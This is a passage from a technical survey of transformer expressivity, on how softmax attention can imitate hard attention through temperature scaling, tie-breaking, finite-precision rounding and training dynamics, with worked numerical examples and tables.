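Temperature scaling multiplies the scores by a factor that grows with the input. Chiang and Cholak, and later Nakanishi, experimented with temperatures proportional to 1/log n, the rate at which a constant score gap offsets dilution. *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers* (Saha, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses such scaling in a proof about how fast any algorithm can run a transformer. Each head in the proof checks whether a 0/1 vector belongs to a triple with no coordinate where all three vectors have a 1. Each score is minus the number of coordinates where all three have a 1, so the scores are whole numbers and the score gap is at least 1. With average-hard attention, an output is 2 if there is no such triple and at most 1.5 if there is.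 The final answer depends on the sum of all NHL outputs, for N tokens, H heads per layer and L layers, so each output can be off by at most about 1/(4NHL). Scaling the queries and keys by a factor of order log(NHL) is enough to achieve this accuracy with soft attention, because the exponential turns a logarithm in the scores into a power of NHL in the weights.

Another technique is to round the intermediate results. Sanford and colleagues round to about log n bits, but Yang and colleagues show that a feed-forward network of fixed size can't do this at every input length. Rounding to p bits is a staircase function with 2ᵖ steps, and each step needs its own linear piece. A network with ℓ layers of m ReLU units (units that replace negative inputs with zero) has at most (2m)^ℓ pieces. When n is 1,000, p is about 10, so one layer needs at least 512 units, and two layers need at least 16 units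 each. At constant depth, the width must grow as a power of n. Li and colleagues round to constant precision instead, but the size of their vectors depends on n.

Layer normalisation breaks the Lipschitz assumption because it divides a vector by its standard deviation, which can be arbitrarily small. As Hayakawa and Sato note, layer normalisation can magnify a difference by a factor proportional to n, enough to cancel the 1/n in Hahn's lemma. The MAJORITY construction relies on this, but implementations add a small constant to the variance, which limits the effect. With a constant of 0.00001, the pair (1/7, 0) still becomes about (1, −1), but (1/700, 0) becomes only about (0.22, −0.22).

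Hayakawa and Sato use a variant of layer normalisation to recognise Dyck-k in five layers without position embeddings. A starting token at position 0 gets the score a, and all other tokens score 0. A head then returns two numbers at position i:

exp(a)/(exp(a) + i) and d/(exp(a) + i)

where d is the current nesting depth. Both shrink as i grows, but their ratio doesn't. With a = 0 and d = 2, the pair is (1/11, 2/11) at position 10 and (1/1001, 2/1001) at position 1,000. Dividing each pair by its length gives (0.447, 0.894) both times, so later layers receive a measure of depth that doesn't fade.

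A later head has the harder task of selecting the nearest opening bracket at the right depth. Hayakawa and Sato encode position i as an angle whose tangent is i/exp(a), and neighbouring angles differ by only about exp(a)/i² when i is large. They multiply the scores by "sufficiently large" constants to make the head select sharply. The constants needed grow with the input length, so the selection still depends on length even though layer normalisation has removed that dependence from the depth measure.

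With unbounded position embeddings, the growth in attention scores comes from the input. A "since" head uses the same scores for every query, so its query can be the number n, read from the position embedding. This multiplies the scores by n, which has the same effect as a temperature of 1/n.

None of this is necessary if we fix a maximum length in advance and choose the weights to suit it. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* contains such a theorem for rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle proportional to their position. For any maximum length, one softmax layer with a two-dimensional rotation can copy the token a given number of places back, if that token is a letter. The layer gives all the keys the same direction and sets each query to line up with the key at the required offset. But if the head must distinguish n₀ offsets on one circle, two of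 them lie within an angle of 2π/n₀ of each other. For unit vectors, the score gap between those two is at most 1 − cos(2π/n₀), about 0.002 for 100 offsets and 0.00002 for 1,000, so the same weights will not work for much longer inputs.

### Breaking ties with softmax

Yang and colleagues want simulations that cover a whole class of hard-attention transformers and use one set of parameters for every input length. Their simulations use temperature scaling or unbounded embeddings and omit layer normalisation.

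They start from a bound by Edelman and colleagues. If the score gap is g, the hard and soft weights differ by at most 2n·exp(−g), summed over all positions. The factor n is dilution again. To remove it, Yang and colleagues arrange the scores so that distant positions compete less than near ones. Suppose the scores fall by at least g with every step away from the winner. The two nearest competitors then have at most exp(−g) times the winner's weight, the next two at most exp(−2g), and so on. Together they have at most

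2exp(−g) / (1 − exp(−g))

times the winner's weight, however long the input. With g = 3, the winner keeps at least 0.90 of the total. If 999 competitors all sat exactly 3 below the winner, it would keep 0.02. Yang and colleagues show that the head's output is within 4exp(−g) times the largest absolute value at any position, which for g = 3 and values between 0 and 1 is an error below 0.2.

Their tie-breaking term produces this pattern. Let the original scores s₁, …, sₙ have a score gap of at least 1, possibly with ties for the top, and replace each score by

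2gn(sⱼ + j/(2n))

The scores of two tied positions now differ by g for every step between them, so the rightmost scores highest. Any other position starts at least 1 below the tied ones. The term j/(2n) can close less than half of that gap, so after scaling the position is still at least gn below, which is more than the pattern requires. Subtracting j/(2n) instead breaks ties in favor of the leftmost position.

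We can now repair the "since" head, which gave the same softmax output on both test strings. In both strings, the scores at the four visible positions were 1, 1, 0 and 0. With n = 5 and g = 3, they become 33, 36, 9 and 12, so position 2 gets a weight of 0.953 and position 1 gets 0.047. The head now returns 0.953 for a#bb#, which has its value of 1 at position 2, and 0.047 for #abb#, which has it at position 1.

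A feed-forward layer removes the remaining error. Yang and colleagues treat any number up to 1/4 as false and any number from 3/4 as true, and apply

f(x) = 2 max(0, x − 1/4) − 2 max(0, x − 3/4)

This function maps 0.047 to exactly 0 and 0.953 to exactly 1. The next module therefore receives an exact truth value, and errors don't build up however deeply the formulas are nested.

The "previous symbol" operator needs another trick, because a head at position i can see i itself and must avoid selecting it. Yang and colleagues use two heads, one for the rightmost even position up to i and one for the rightmost odd position. If i is odd, the feed-forward layer uses the result from the even position, and vice versa.

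The two kinds of operator together express every star-free language. Every unique-hard transformer with masks and no position embeddings therefore has a soft-attention counterpart that gives exact answers. The counterpart uses a temperature of 1/n and the bounded position embeddings i/n and (−1)ⁱ. It is compiled from a logical formula, so it may differ from the original in more than the replacement of hardmax with softmax.

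Yang and colleagues argue that the factor of n is optimal because, by Hahn's lemma, some activation must grow by that factor to keep the margin fixed. Some readers may object that the case for the temperature should not rest on the lemma alone, since a factor of ln n is enough to offset dilution when the gap is constant.

Tie-breaking gives a more direct reason. If any two neighbouring positions may tie, and the right-hand one must get at least twice the weight of the other, then its score after division by τ must be higher by at least ln 2. Over n positions, the tie-breaking terms divided by τ must rise by at least (n − 1) ln 2. If the scores are bounded before the division, 1/τ must therefore grow at least in proportion to n.

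The final length n isn't available while a model is generating text, so the model can't use j/(2n). Yang and colleagues use −1/j instead. Neighbouring values of 1/j differ by only about 1/j², so the temperature at position i must fall to 1/i². The model can compute 1/i with two uniform heads and a feed-forward layer. The first head averages the values +1, −1, +1, … and returns 1 at the first position and at most 1/3 at any later one, which lets the feed-forward layer mark the first position. The second head averages this marker over i positions and returns 1/i.

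### Recovering a count from an average

Yang and colleagues also simulate the temporal logic with counting that Barceló and colleagues introduced. As in the average-hard construction for PARITY, one head averages and another looks up the result. If some formula is true at c of the i visible positions, the lookup head gives position j the score

3(2cj − j²)/i

and the value j. The score is highest at j = c, and at a temperature of 1/n it falls by at least 3(j − c)² as j moves away. The head returns c to within 1/4, which is close enough to compare counts. (A separate test handles c = 0.)

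For PARITY, the value at position j can be 1 if j is odd and 0 if it is even. With four 1s in a string of seven bits, the last position attends to position 4 with a weight of 0.91 and to positions 3 and 5 with about 0.045 each. The output is 0.09, which the feed-forward layer turns into exactly 0. The answer now has a fixed margin at every length instead of a margin of 1/N², but the network relies on a temperature of 1/n and embeddings that contain j². According to Yang and colleagues, without temperature scaling the embeddings would have to grow like n³.

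### Temperature and score gap

In general, average-hard transformers can compute with fractions as well as truth values and whole numbers. A head may return any fraction, later layers may combine fractions in any way, and no feed-forward layer of fixed size can round all the results to the right value.

Average-hard attention is the low-temperature limit of softmax, so on any given input the output of the whole network approaches the average-hard output as the temperature falls. This is a common argument that soft attention can approximate average-hard attention, and Yang and colleagues think it is probably why many researchers are confident that it can. The argument guarantees a suitable temperature for each input length n, but it doesn't show how quickly that temperature must fall as n grows. The temperature could be 1/n or smaller than 2⁻ⁿ.

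When scores tie in a later layer, errors from the layer below must shrink faster than the temperature for soft attention to imitate hard attention. Suppose two scores tie under hard attention, but these errors put them 0.01 apart under soft attention. At τ = 0.01, softmax divides that difference by 0.01 and gives the two positions weights of 0.73 and 0.27 instead of one half each.

Yang and colleagues bound both effects. Let ε be the error in a layer's input, g the smallest score gap for inputs of length n, and x the largest absolute value in the input embeddings (or 1, if that is larger). For τ ≤ 1 and sufficiently small ε, the error in the layer's output is at most

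K·x·(n·exp(−g/τ) + (x/τ)·ε)

where K doesn't depend on n. The term n·exp(−g/τ) is new error from replacing hardmax with softmax. The other term is old error, which the layer magnifies by up to K·x²/τ. Lowering the temperature reduces the new error but magnifies the old error more.

For example, suppose K, x and g are all 1 and n is 1,000. At τ = 0.1, the bound is 0.045 after one layer, 0.50 after two and 5.0 after three, which is too large to be useful. At τ = 0.05, it is 0.000002 after one layer and 0.0009 after three. Lowering the temperature eventually shrinks the bound because the exponential shrinks faster than any power of 1/τ grows.

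The resulting theorem says that the same network, with softmax in place of average hardmax, can approximate the original to within any chosen inverse power of n if

1/τ is of order (1/g)·log(nx/g)

For a constant score gap and embeddings of at most polynomial size, 1/τ grows like log n, in line with the dilution formula. If the gap is 1/nᵏ instead, then 1/τ grows like nᵏ log n. The constant factor in these rates depends exponentially on the number of layers.

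| What soft attention imitates | Temperature | Position embeddings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique-hard attention with masks | 1/n | Bounded | Exact |
| The same, backward-looking, length unknown | 1/i² | Bounded | Exact |
| Temporal logic with counting | 1/n | Up to n² | Exact |
| Average-hard attention with gap 1/nᵏ | About 1/(nᵏ log n) | As in the original | Approximate |

Every average-hard transformer has a positive gap at each length, because there are only finitely many inputs of that length, but the gap may be tiny. For the "until" head that Barceló and colleagues built, the theorem requires 1/τ to be at least about 10¹⁴ at position 20. Compiling the same operator with a tie-breaking term requires only 1/τ = n. The required temperature therefore depends on the construction as well as the task.

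The k-hop induction task is another example. Sanford and colleagues built an average-hard transformer for it with a gap of order 1/n², so direct substitution would need 1/τ of order n² log n. Yang and colleagues instead write one hop as a formula, round its result and repeat both steps k times, with 1/τ = n.

Rounding between steps isn't always an option. Yang and colleagues express Dyck-k as a program in S-RASP, a small programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. The program computes the depth at each position, finds the nearest earlier bracket at the same depth and checks that the types match. Average-hard transformers can run any S-RASP program with a gap of order 1/n³, so soft attention can do so with 1/τ of order n³ log n. The final answer is exact because the error is smaller than the fixed distance between the outputs for acceptance and rejection. They conjecture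 that the logic with counting can't define Dyck-2. If they are right, their exact simulation of that logic doesn't cover Dyck-2.

### When two thirds of the weight is enough

Soft attention can imitate hard attention without putting nearly all its weight on one position if the values come from a small set. Hayakawa and Sato's construction represents each bracket type as a vector of 1s and −1s, and the starting token as a vector of zeros. They show that a closing bracket can retrieve its partner's type exactly whenever the partner has more than two thirds of the attention weight.

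The proof takes one coordinate at a time. Let w be the weight on the selected position. All values lie between −1 and 1, so the other positions can shift the output by at most 1 − w in either direction:

- If the selected value is 1, the output is at least w − (1 − w) = 2w − 1.
- If it is 0, the output lies between −(1 − w) and 1 − w.
- If it is −1, the output is at most 1 − 2w.

If the weight w on the partner is above 2/3, thresholds at 1/3 and −1/3 recover each value in its vector. A value of 1 gives an output of at least 2w − 1, which is above 1/3, and a value of 0 gives an output of at most 1 − w, which is below 1/3. The negative case is symmetric. Suppose the partner's vector is (1, −1) and all the remaining weight falls on (−1, −1). With w = 0.7, the output is (0.4, −1), which the thresholds correctly map to (1, −1). With w = 0.6, the output is (0.2, −1), which they map to (0, −1).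 A weight of exactly 2/3 is not enough in general, because a 1 with all the remaining weight on −1 and a 0 with all the remaining weight on 1 both give 1/3. If 0 were not a possible value, any weight above 1/2 would be enough.

A feed-forward layer with fixed weights needs a gap between the inputs it rounds to 0 and those it rounds to 1, because its output is continuous. For instance, if w is at least 3/4, a selected 0 gives at most 1/4 and a selected 1 gives at least 1/2, so the layer's output can rise from 0 to 1 between 1/4 and 1/2.

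An argmax reading of such a head can therefore be exactly right about what the head passes on, even with 30 per cent of the weight elsewhere. This depends on the values coming from a small set and a later layer rounding the result. An attention map doesn't show whether either condition holds, and neither does in the earlier example with six positions.

### C-RASP: programs built on uniform attention

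Selection is the hard part for soft attention, while averaging comes free. Yang and Chiang took averaging as their starting point in 2024 when they introduced C-RASP, a small programming language for the computations that uniform attention supports. A C-RASP program computes truth values and whole numbers at every position of a string. It can

- test which symbol stands at the current position;
- combine truth values with "and", "or" and "not";
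- count the positions up to the current one where some statement is true;
- add and subtract counts, and compare the results.

MAJORITY takes one comparison, whether the count of 1s exceeds the count of 0s. Dyck-1 takes a little more. A string is balanced if it has equally many opening and closing brackets and if the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones along the way. Here is the program's working on a string that fails:

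| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | ( | ) | ) | ( |
| Opening brackets so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Closing brackets so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| More closing than opening? | no | no | yes | no |
| Number of "yes" answers so far | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The bracket counts are equal at position 4, but the last row isn't 0, so the program rejects the string. Unique-hard attention, by contrast, can't recognise Dyck-1.

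A softmax head can compute each count by setting all scores to zero, which gives each of the i positions it attends to a weight of 1/i. The head then returns the count divided by i. Every count at position i has the same divisor, so comparing the fractions gives the same answer as comparing the counts. This requires no score gap or low temperature, and dilution does no harm because the weights are meant to be uniform. Hahn's lemma still applies to the margin, since a difference of one between two counts becomes a difference of 1/i between the fractions, which Yang and Chiang magnify with layer normalisation.

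C-RASP idealises attention as uniform, the opposite of unique-hard attention. In the flip-flop task, a uniform head gives the latest write instruction the same weight as every earlier one, and C-RASP has no operation for picking out the latest. It would be meaningless to interpret a uniform counting head by its argmax, because all its visible positions tie for the highest weight.

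## Finite precision: when rounding turns soft attention into hard attention

Dilution and Hahn's lemma both assume exact arithmetic. Computers store each number in a fixed number of bits, usually 16 or 32 in a transformer, and round whatever doesn't fit. A small enough weight therefore becomes exactly zero, as in hard attention. But rounding also makes averages inexact, which can prevent the counting that C-RASP programs rely on.

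### Underflow and absorption

Softmax routines normally subtract the highest score from every score before taking exponentials, which prevents very large intermediate numbers. The top position then contributes exp(0) = 1 to the softmax denominator, and a position whose score is lower by g contributes exp(−g).

If exp(−g) is at most half the smallest positive number in the format, it rounds to zero, which is called underflow. The smallest positive 32-bit number is 2⁻¹⁴⁹, so underflow begins at g = 150 ln 2, or about 104. In binary16, the standard 16-bit format, the smallest positive number is 2⁻²⁴, so underflow begins at g = 25 ln 2, or about 17. Bfloat16, another common 16-bit format, has a range close to that of 32-bit numbers but keeps fewer digits.

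Absorption, in which adding a small term to a large total leaves the total unchanged, begins at much smaller gaps. It happens when the term is less than half the spacing between neighbouring representable numbers near the total.

| Format | Gap where exp(−g) becomes 0 | Gap where 1 + exp(−g) becomes 1 | Where a running total of 1s gets stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| binary16 | 17.3 | 7.6 | 2,048 |
| bfloat16 | 92.9 | 5.5 | 256 |
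| 32-bit | 104.0 | 16.6 | 16,777,216 |

(Some hardware replaces the very smallest numbers in a format with zero. Underflow then begins at about 9.7 in binary16 and 87 in the other two.)

Underflow removes a position from the head's output whatever its value, but whether absorption does depends on the values being added. In a 32-bit head with one competitor scoring 17 below the winner, the denominator rounds to 1, so the winner's weight is exactly 1, but the competitor still has a weight of about 4 × 10⁻⁸. If the winner's value is 10 and the competitor's is 2, the competitor's contribution disappears when the head adds it to 10. If the winner's value is 0 instead, the head returns about 8 × 10⁻⁸.

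The order of addition matters too. When a million competitors each score 17 below the winner, a 32-bit sum that starts with the winner's term of 1 stays at 1, so the winner's weight is 1. Adding the competitors' terms first gives a sum of about 1.04 and a winner's weight of 0.96.

A gap of 104 is very large. When the runner-up gets 1% of the winner's weight, the gap is only ln 100, or about 4.6. With 64 entries in each key, the head divides dot products by 8, so they must differ by 832 to produce a gap of 104. If the attention map of a 32-bit head shows visible weight on the runner-up, that weight is far from underflow.

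### Fixed precision and the "past" operator

Yang and Chiang had shown that C-RASP can express everything that fixed-precision soft attention computes with a strict mask, which hides the current and later positions. In *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, Li and Cotterell (2025) found the exact class, which is smaller than the class C-RASP can express. Their transformers use softmax, numbers from a fixed finite set, a strict mask and no position encoding. These transformers recognise exactly the languages definable in temporal logic with "past" as the only temporal operator. The formula "past φ" is true at a position if φ is true at some earlier position.

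This logic can define the strings that begin with b, because a formula can state that some earlier position holds a b and has nothing before it. It can't define the strings that end with b. The transformer answers at an end marker, so it has to look back for the last symbol. Li and Cotterell also describe the class in terms of finite automata, machines that move between a fixed number of states as they read a string. A language belongs to the class if its smallest automaton never returns to a state after leaving it. An automaton that recognises strings ending with b must switch back and forth between states as it reads a's and b's.

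The upper bound relies on the limits of rounded sums. The softmax denominator adds non-negative numbers, and beyond some point further terms no longer change the total. The logic therefore only has to count up to a threshold, which it can do. For example, "at least two earlier positions satisfy φ" is written "past (φ and past φ)". In the weighted sum of values, only a bounded number of weights can be non-zero, because they add up to about 1 and none can be smaller than the smallest positive number the format can represent. Li and Cotterell call this bound the maximum attention span. It is about 17 million positions for binary16 and 7 × 10⁴⁴ for 32-bit numbers.

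The span also causes trouble for the construction. To compute "past φ", a head spreads its weight evenly over the earlier positions where φ is true and returns 1 if there are any. If there are too many, every weight rounds to zero and the head wrongly returns 0. Li and Cotterell fix this with another layer. Here is the method with a span of only two positions:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
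| φ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| First head: past φ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| φ and first head | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second head: an earlier 1 in the row above | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First head or second head | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first head fails from position 4 onwards. But its failure limits the number of 1s in the next row, so the second head never has too many positions to cover, and the last row is correct everywhere.

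### Length-generalisation experiments

Li and Cotterell trained transformers of this kind on twelve languages, using strings of up to 40 symbols, and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. They used five random seeds and three learning rates for each language, and counted a language as recognised if at least one run reached 100 per cent accuracy. LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network trained for comparison, met this standard on all twelve.

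The transformers succeeded on all five languages inside the predicted class and failed on all seven outside it. These are some of the results:

| Language | In the class? | Best run (%) | Mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings that begin with b | Yes | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| Strings that end with b | No | 64.8 | 57.3 |
| Dyck-1 with depth at most 1 | No | 87.7 | 71.5 |
| Dyck-1 with depth at most 2 | No | 83.4 | 64.2 |
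| PARITY | No | 52.1 | 50.6 |

They also trained models to predict the next symbol in three languages. The models made perfect predictions on the two languages inside the class, and a linear classifier could read the automaton's state from the models' vectors. On the language outside the class, the best model predicted 98.3 per cent of symbols correctly, but even a nonlinear classifier couldn't fully separate the states.

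The predictions were right every time, but rounding can't be the reason for the failures. The models used 32-bit numbers, and Li and Cotterell note that the strings never exceeded the attention span. Depth-1 brackets can also be recognized by simple counting, since the opening brackets so far must exceed the closing ones by 0 or 1 at every position, and by 0 at the end. At length 500, the head only has to detect a difference of 1/500, which is easy in 32 bits. The experiments therefore show which solutions training finds, but the proof about very long strings doesn't explain why training misses the others.

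### Why the direction of the tie-break matters

The language of strings that end with b is star-free, so a unique-hard transformer with rightmost tie-breaking can recognise it. Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2025) showed in *Unique Hard Attention* that leftmost tie-breaking is weaker. With a strict mask, no position encoding and finite precision, leftmost unique-hard transformers recognise exactly the languages of the "past" logic, the same class that soft-attention transformers recognise.

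The difference appears when a head has to read the symbol just before the current position. Here is what several heads return on the string abbab:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | a | b | b | a | b |
| Correct answer | – | a | b | b | a |
| Rightmost, all scores equal | – | a | b | b | a |
| Leftmost, all scores equal | – | a | a | a | a |
| Leftmost, b scores higher | – | a | b | b | b |
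| Leftmost, a scores higher | – | a | a | a | a |

When all scores are equal, rightmost tie-breaking selects the last visible position, which is always the previous one. Under leftmost tie-breaking, a head selects a new position only if that position's score is higher than every earlier one. Without position information, there are only finitely many possible queries and scores, so the head selects from a bounded number of positions, however long the string. It therefore cannot always select the previous position, which changes at every step.

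Rightmost attention can simulate leftmost attention in two steps. To find the first b, one head marks every position that has a b before it. The first b is the only b left unmarked, and a second head selects it. If the mask hides earlier positions instead of later ones, the nearest visible position is the leftmost, and leftmost tie-breaking becomes the stronger rule.

Li and Cotterell show that, at fixed precision, average-hard attention also has the same power as soft attention, so three of the four kinds are equally powerful. This equivalence concerns the classes of languages they recognize, and doesn't imply that a soft head puts its weight on the leftmost of several tied positions.

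Jerad and colleagues suggest that this explains why trained transformers struggle to find the latest write instruction in the flip-flop task. They also suggest that position encodings that favour recent tokens help because they approximate rightmost tie-breaking. Both ideas are plausible, but their paper is purely theoretical and doesn't test them.

### Exact selection in a 32-bit kernel

Underflow can make a soft head identical to a unique-hard one. Zhou and Lu (2026), in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, prove this for a precisely specified softmax kernel, the routine that computes attention. The kernel subtracts the highest score, applies a 32-bit exponential that returns exactly 0 for any input of −256 or below, adds up the numerator and denominator in 32 bits, and divides once. If one position's score is at least 256 higher than every other, its exponential is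 1 and the rest are 0. The head's output then equals that position's value bit for bit, however many positions there are. Any gap above 104 would be enough, but 256 is a convenient power of two.

They use this to simulate Turing machines with a looped transformer, which applies the same layer many times before it writes each token. Every head copies a symbol from a fixed distance back, so one position scores 256 and all the others score 0. The transformer can compute much more than the "past" logic can express because it has position information and writes intermediate tokens.

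Zhou and Lu's result requires a kernel that doesn't put a positive floor under the exponentials, cap the scores or add a small constant to the denominator. The winner's value must also be exactly representable, as 0 and 1 are. They don't claim that production kernels meet all these conditions, that the result extends to exact arithmetic, or that training would find such weights. The result also requires a unique winner, so it provides no way to break ties.

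Even in exact arithmetic, a gap of 256 leaves each competitor with about 10⁻¹¹¹ of the winner's weight, so a million competitors would make no practical difference. Underflow matters to the proof because it lets one constant gap work at every input length, whereas exact softmax needs a gap that grows like ln n.

### Low precision with chain of thought

*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) also simulates Turing machines, but without relying on underflow. The model's depth and width grow like log n, where n is the maximum context length, while its numbers still use few bits.

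They start from average-hard transformers whose vectors contain only −1, 0 and 1. Dot products are then whole numbers, so the score gap is at least 1/√d, where d is the number of entries in each key. Multiplying both queries and keys by c raises the gap to c²/√d, so the earlier bound on the difference between soft and hard weights becomes 2n·exp(−c²/√d). With d = 64 and n = 1,000,000 positions, c = 12.4 brings the bound below 0.01. In their construction d grows like log n, so c only has to grow like (log n)^(3/4).

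Binary formats still can't represent equal weights such as 1/3 exactly, and increasing c doesn't fix this. An extra feed-forward layer therefore rounds any entry within 1/4 of −1, 0 or 1 to that number. Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that bfloat16 is precise enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens.

Their simulation has to find the latest token that wrote to a given cell of the machine's tape, much as in the flip-flop task. It represents each position in binary and finds the latest match one bit at a time, using a number of layers proportional to the number of bits, rather than tilting the scores towards recent positions. In every head of the average-hard version, either a single position has the highest score or all the positions tied for highest have the same value. Copying from any top-scoring position therefore gives exactly the right output, so an argmax reading is correct even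 where the weight is spread over several positions.

Brösamle and Eckstein tested whether size or precision matters more in training by teaching small transformers to solve Sudokus by writing out a search. Six-layer models trained on solutions of up to 16,384 tokens failed on many puzzles with solutions well below that length. Adding two layers fixed the problem, but switching from bfloat16 to 32-bit activations made almost no difference. This result supports their emphasis on model size, although it comes from only one task.

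### Precision that grows with the input

Counting needs more bits as the input grows. A head that returns the fraction of 1s must distinguish 5,000/10,000 from 5,001/10,000 to compute MAJORITY. In binary16, numbers just above 0.5 are about 0.0005 apart, so both fractions round to 0.5. Such rounding errors start at about 4,000 positions, long before the individual weights underflow. In 32 bits they start at about 34 million positions.

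Separating k/n from (k + 1)/n takes about log₂ n bits, or 10 for a thousand positions and 20 for a million. According to the 2024 lecture notes *Transformers with softmax attention*, Merrill and Sabharwal chose precision proportional to log n because at constant precision a uniform head's weights all round to zero once n is large enough. They proved that softmax transformers with log n precision recognise only languages in TC0, an upper bound that couldn't be drawn from the earlier proof for average-hard attention. This precision also makes it possible again to recognise MAJORITY.

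### Which hard-attention theorems survive rounding

The languages of the "past" logic are all star-free, which settles how the main hard-attention theorems apply to fixed-precision softmax with a strict mask and no position information:

| Theorem about hard attention | With fixed-precision softmax |
|---|---|
| PARITY and Dyck are out of reach | True |
| Only languages in AC0 | True |
| Only star-free languages | True, but the actual class is smaller |
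| All star-free languages | False, for example strings that end with b |
| MAJORITY by averaging | False for long enough inputs |
| All languages of the logic with counting | False |

With finite precision, the upper bounds for unique-hard attention also hold for softmax attention, although they fail for softmax in exact arithmetic. Constructions that need rightmost tie-breaking or unlimited counting no longer work.

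These answers concern inputs of every length. A 32-bit model processing a few thousand tokens can still average accurately, so the exact-arithmetic results describe its abilities better than the fixed-precision results do. Rounding also doesn't make each of its heads select one position, because in 32 bits, any position whose score is less than about 104 below the highest score still has a non-zero exponential, and its value can still affect the output.

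## Whether training drives attention towards hard selection

For a trained head to select one position, training has to raise that position's score so far above the rest that the other positions receive negligible attention. There is some reason to expect this, because transformer weights often grow during training, and larger query and key weights act like a lower softmax temperature.

### Norm growth and saturation

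Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*, made this into a general argument. They measure a model's size by its parameter norm, the square root of the sum of its squared parameters. Suppose we multiply every parameter by c. The input to a head usually comes from layer normalisation, which removes any change of scale but then multiplies by learned factors that are now c times larger. The query and key matrices are also c times larger, so queries and keys grow by c² and scores by c⁴. Doubling every parameter multiplies the scores by 16, which has the same effect as dividing the temperature by 16. (Bias terms change this slightly.)

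As c grows, softmax approaches average-hard attention. Merrill and colleagues call the limiting network "saturated" and prove that a network converges to a saturated one if all its parameters diverge at the same rate, up to constant factors.

They then looked for norm growth in 104 training checkpoints of T5-base, a Google language model with 220 million parameters. The norm grew in proportion to the square root of the number of training steps, and the direction of the parameter vector changed less and less. To measure saturation, they multiplied the parameters of four pretrained models by 1,000 and compared the vectors the models produced before and after. In the final layer, the cosine similarity was at least 0.9 for T5 and XLNet but only 0.65 for RoBERTa. Small language models they trained themselves reached 1.00.

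The four models tested date from 2018 and 2019, and T5 was trained with AdaFactor, whereas AdamW is now the dominant optimiser for language models. The test also compared whole representations rather than attention weights. Even at a cosine similarity of 0.9, two vectors are about 26 degrees apart.

The norms of a model's parts also don't have to grow together. Ai2's *Investigating Pretraining Dynamics and Stability with OLMo Checkpoints* describes shrinking embedding norms in a 7-billion-parameter model. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) analyses a simple transformer whose attention pattern settles early, while the norm of its final linear layer keeps growing logarithmically afterwards. In that model the total norm grows because the classifier becomes more confident, so norm growth alone is poor evidence that attention is hardening.

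### Why near-ties don't last

Even if the scores do keep growing, average-hard attention is a stable limit only for exact ties. Take three positions with scores of 3, 2.99 and 2, and multiply all the scores by the same factor:

| Factor | Weight at 3 | Weight at 2.99 | Weight at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.424 | 0.420 | 0.156 |
| 10 | 0.525 | 0.475 | 0.00002 |
| 100 | 0.731 | 0.269 | about 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | about 0 |

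The top two scores differ by 0.01, so the ratio of their weights starts at exp(0.01), or about 1.01. Multiplying the scores by 10 makes the head look average-hard, because the third position has almost no weight while the other two still share the rest. Multiplying the original scores by 1,000 widens the gap to 10 and raises the ratio to about 22,000. A trained head may stop at the average-hard stage, but further growth in the scores would make it select one position.

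Exact ties between attention scores need a structural cause, such as zero query or key weights, or repeated symbols whose scores don't depend on position. Even repeated symbols usually stop tying after the first layer of a causal model, because the different symbols before each occurrence give it a different vector. Rounding can also create ties. For example, bfloat16 stores both 10 and 10.01 as 10.

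Merrill and colleagues found what look like exact ties between attention scores in their small models. After scaling up the parameters, they counted how many positions each head attended to. The counts clustered around 1 and around 41, the average number of visible positions. The cluster at 41 is surprising because multiplying the parameters by 1,000 multiplies the scores by about 10¹², so any ordinary difference between scores should leave a head attending to only one position. They interpret the heads in this cluster as computing averages, but don't explain how training made the scores so nearly equal.

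Parameters growing at the same rate don't guarantee an average-hard limit either. Suppose that at training step t a query weight is t, and the key weights at two positions are t and t + 1/√t. The keys become indistinguishable, so the limiting direction contains a tie and the saturated network averages the two positions. But the actual scores are t² and t² + √t, so their gap grows and softmax selects the second position.

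### Max-margin token selection

A different argument starts from the training objective. Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism*, studied one softmax head with a trainable query vector p. A fixed vector v converts each token into a number, and the head outputs the weighted average of those numbers. Each input has a label of 1 or −1, and training rewards outputs with the same sign as the label. We call the product of a token's number and the label the token's usefulness.

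If one token is strictly more useful than all the others, any weight on the others makes the output worse. No finite query is optimal, because a longer query in the same direction would put more weight on the best token. The query can therefore grow without bound, and only its direction can converge.

Tarzanagh and colleagues relate that direction to a support vector machine, a classical method that separates two groups of points by the widest possible margin. The problem is to find the shortest p such that, in every training input,

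p · (k_selected − k_other) ≥ 1

for every token other than the selected one. In one of their examples, the best token has the key (−0.1, 1) and the other two have (0, 0) and (1, 0). The shortest suitable query is about (−0.10, 0.99), which puts the best token ahead by 1 and 1.1. A query five times as long gives it 98.9 per cent of the weight.

The conditions are restrictive. Starting from any query, gradient descent provably makes the query's length grow without bound if all the tokens other than the best are equally useful. Convergence to the best token's max-margin direction also requires a single training input. With more inputs and tokens of arbitrary usefulness, the query must start long enough and close enough to a suitable direction. The selected token then only has to be more useful than its closest competitors in the support vector problem, so a head can end up selecting a token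 that isn't the best available.

Tarzanagh and colleagues also consider training v together with p, but they follow the best solutions as the limits on the norms are loosened, rather than the steps of gradient descent. In a more realistic test, they trained a vision transformer on small images for 400 epochs. Its attention concentrated on fewer patches as the norm of the combined query-key matrix grew, as the theory predicts. This doesn't show that one caused the other.

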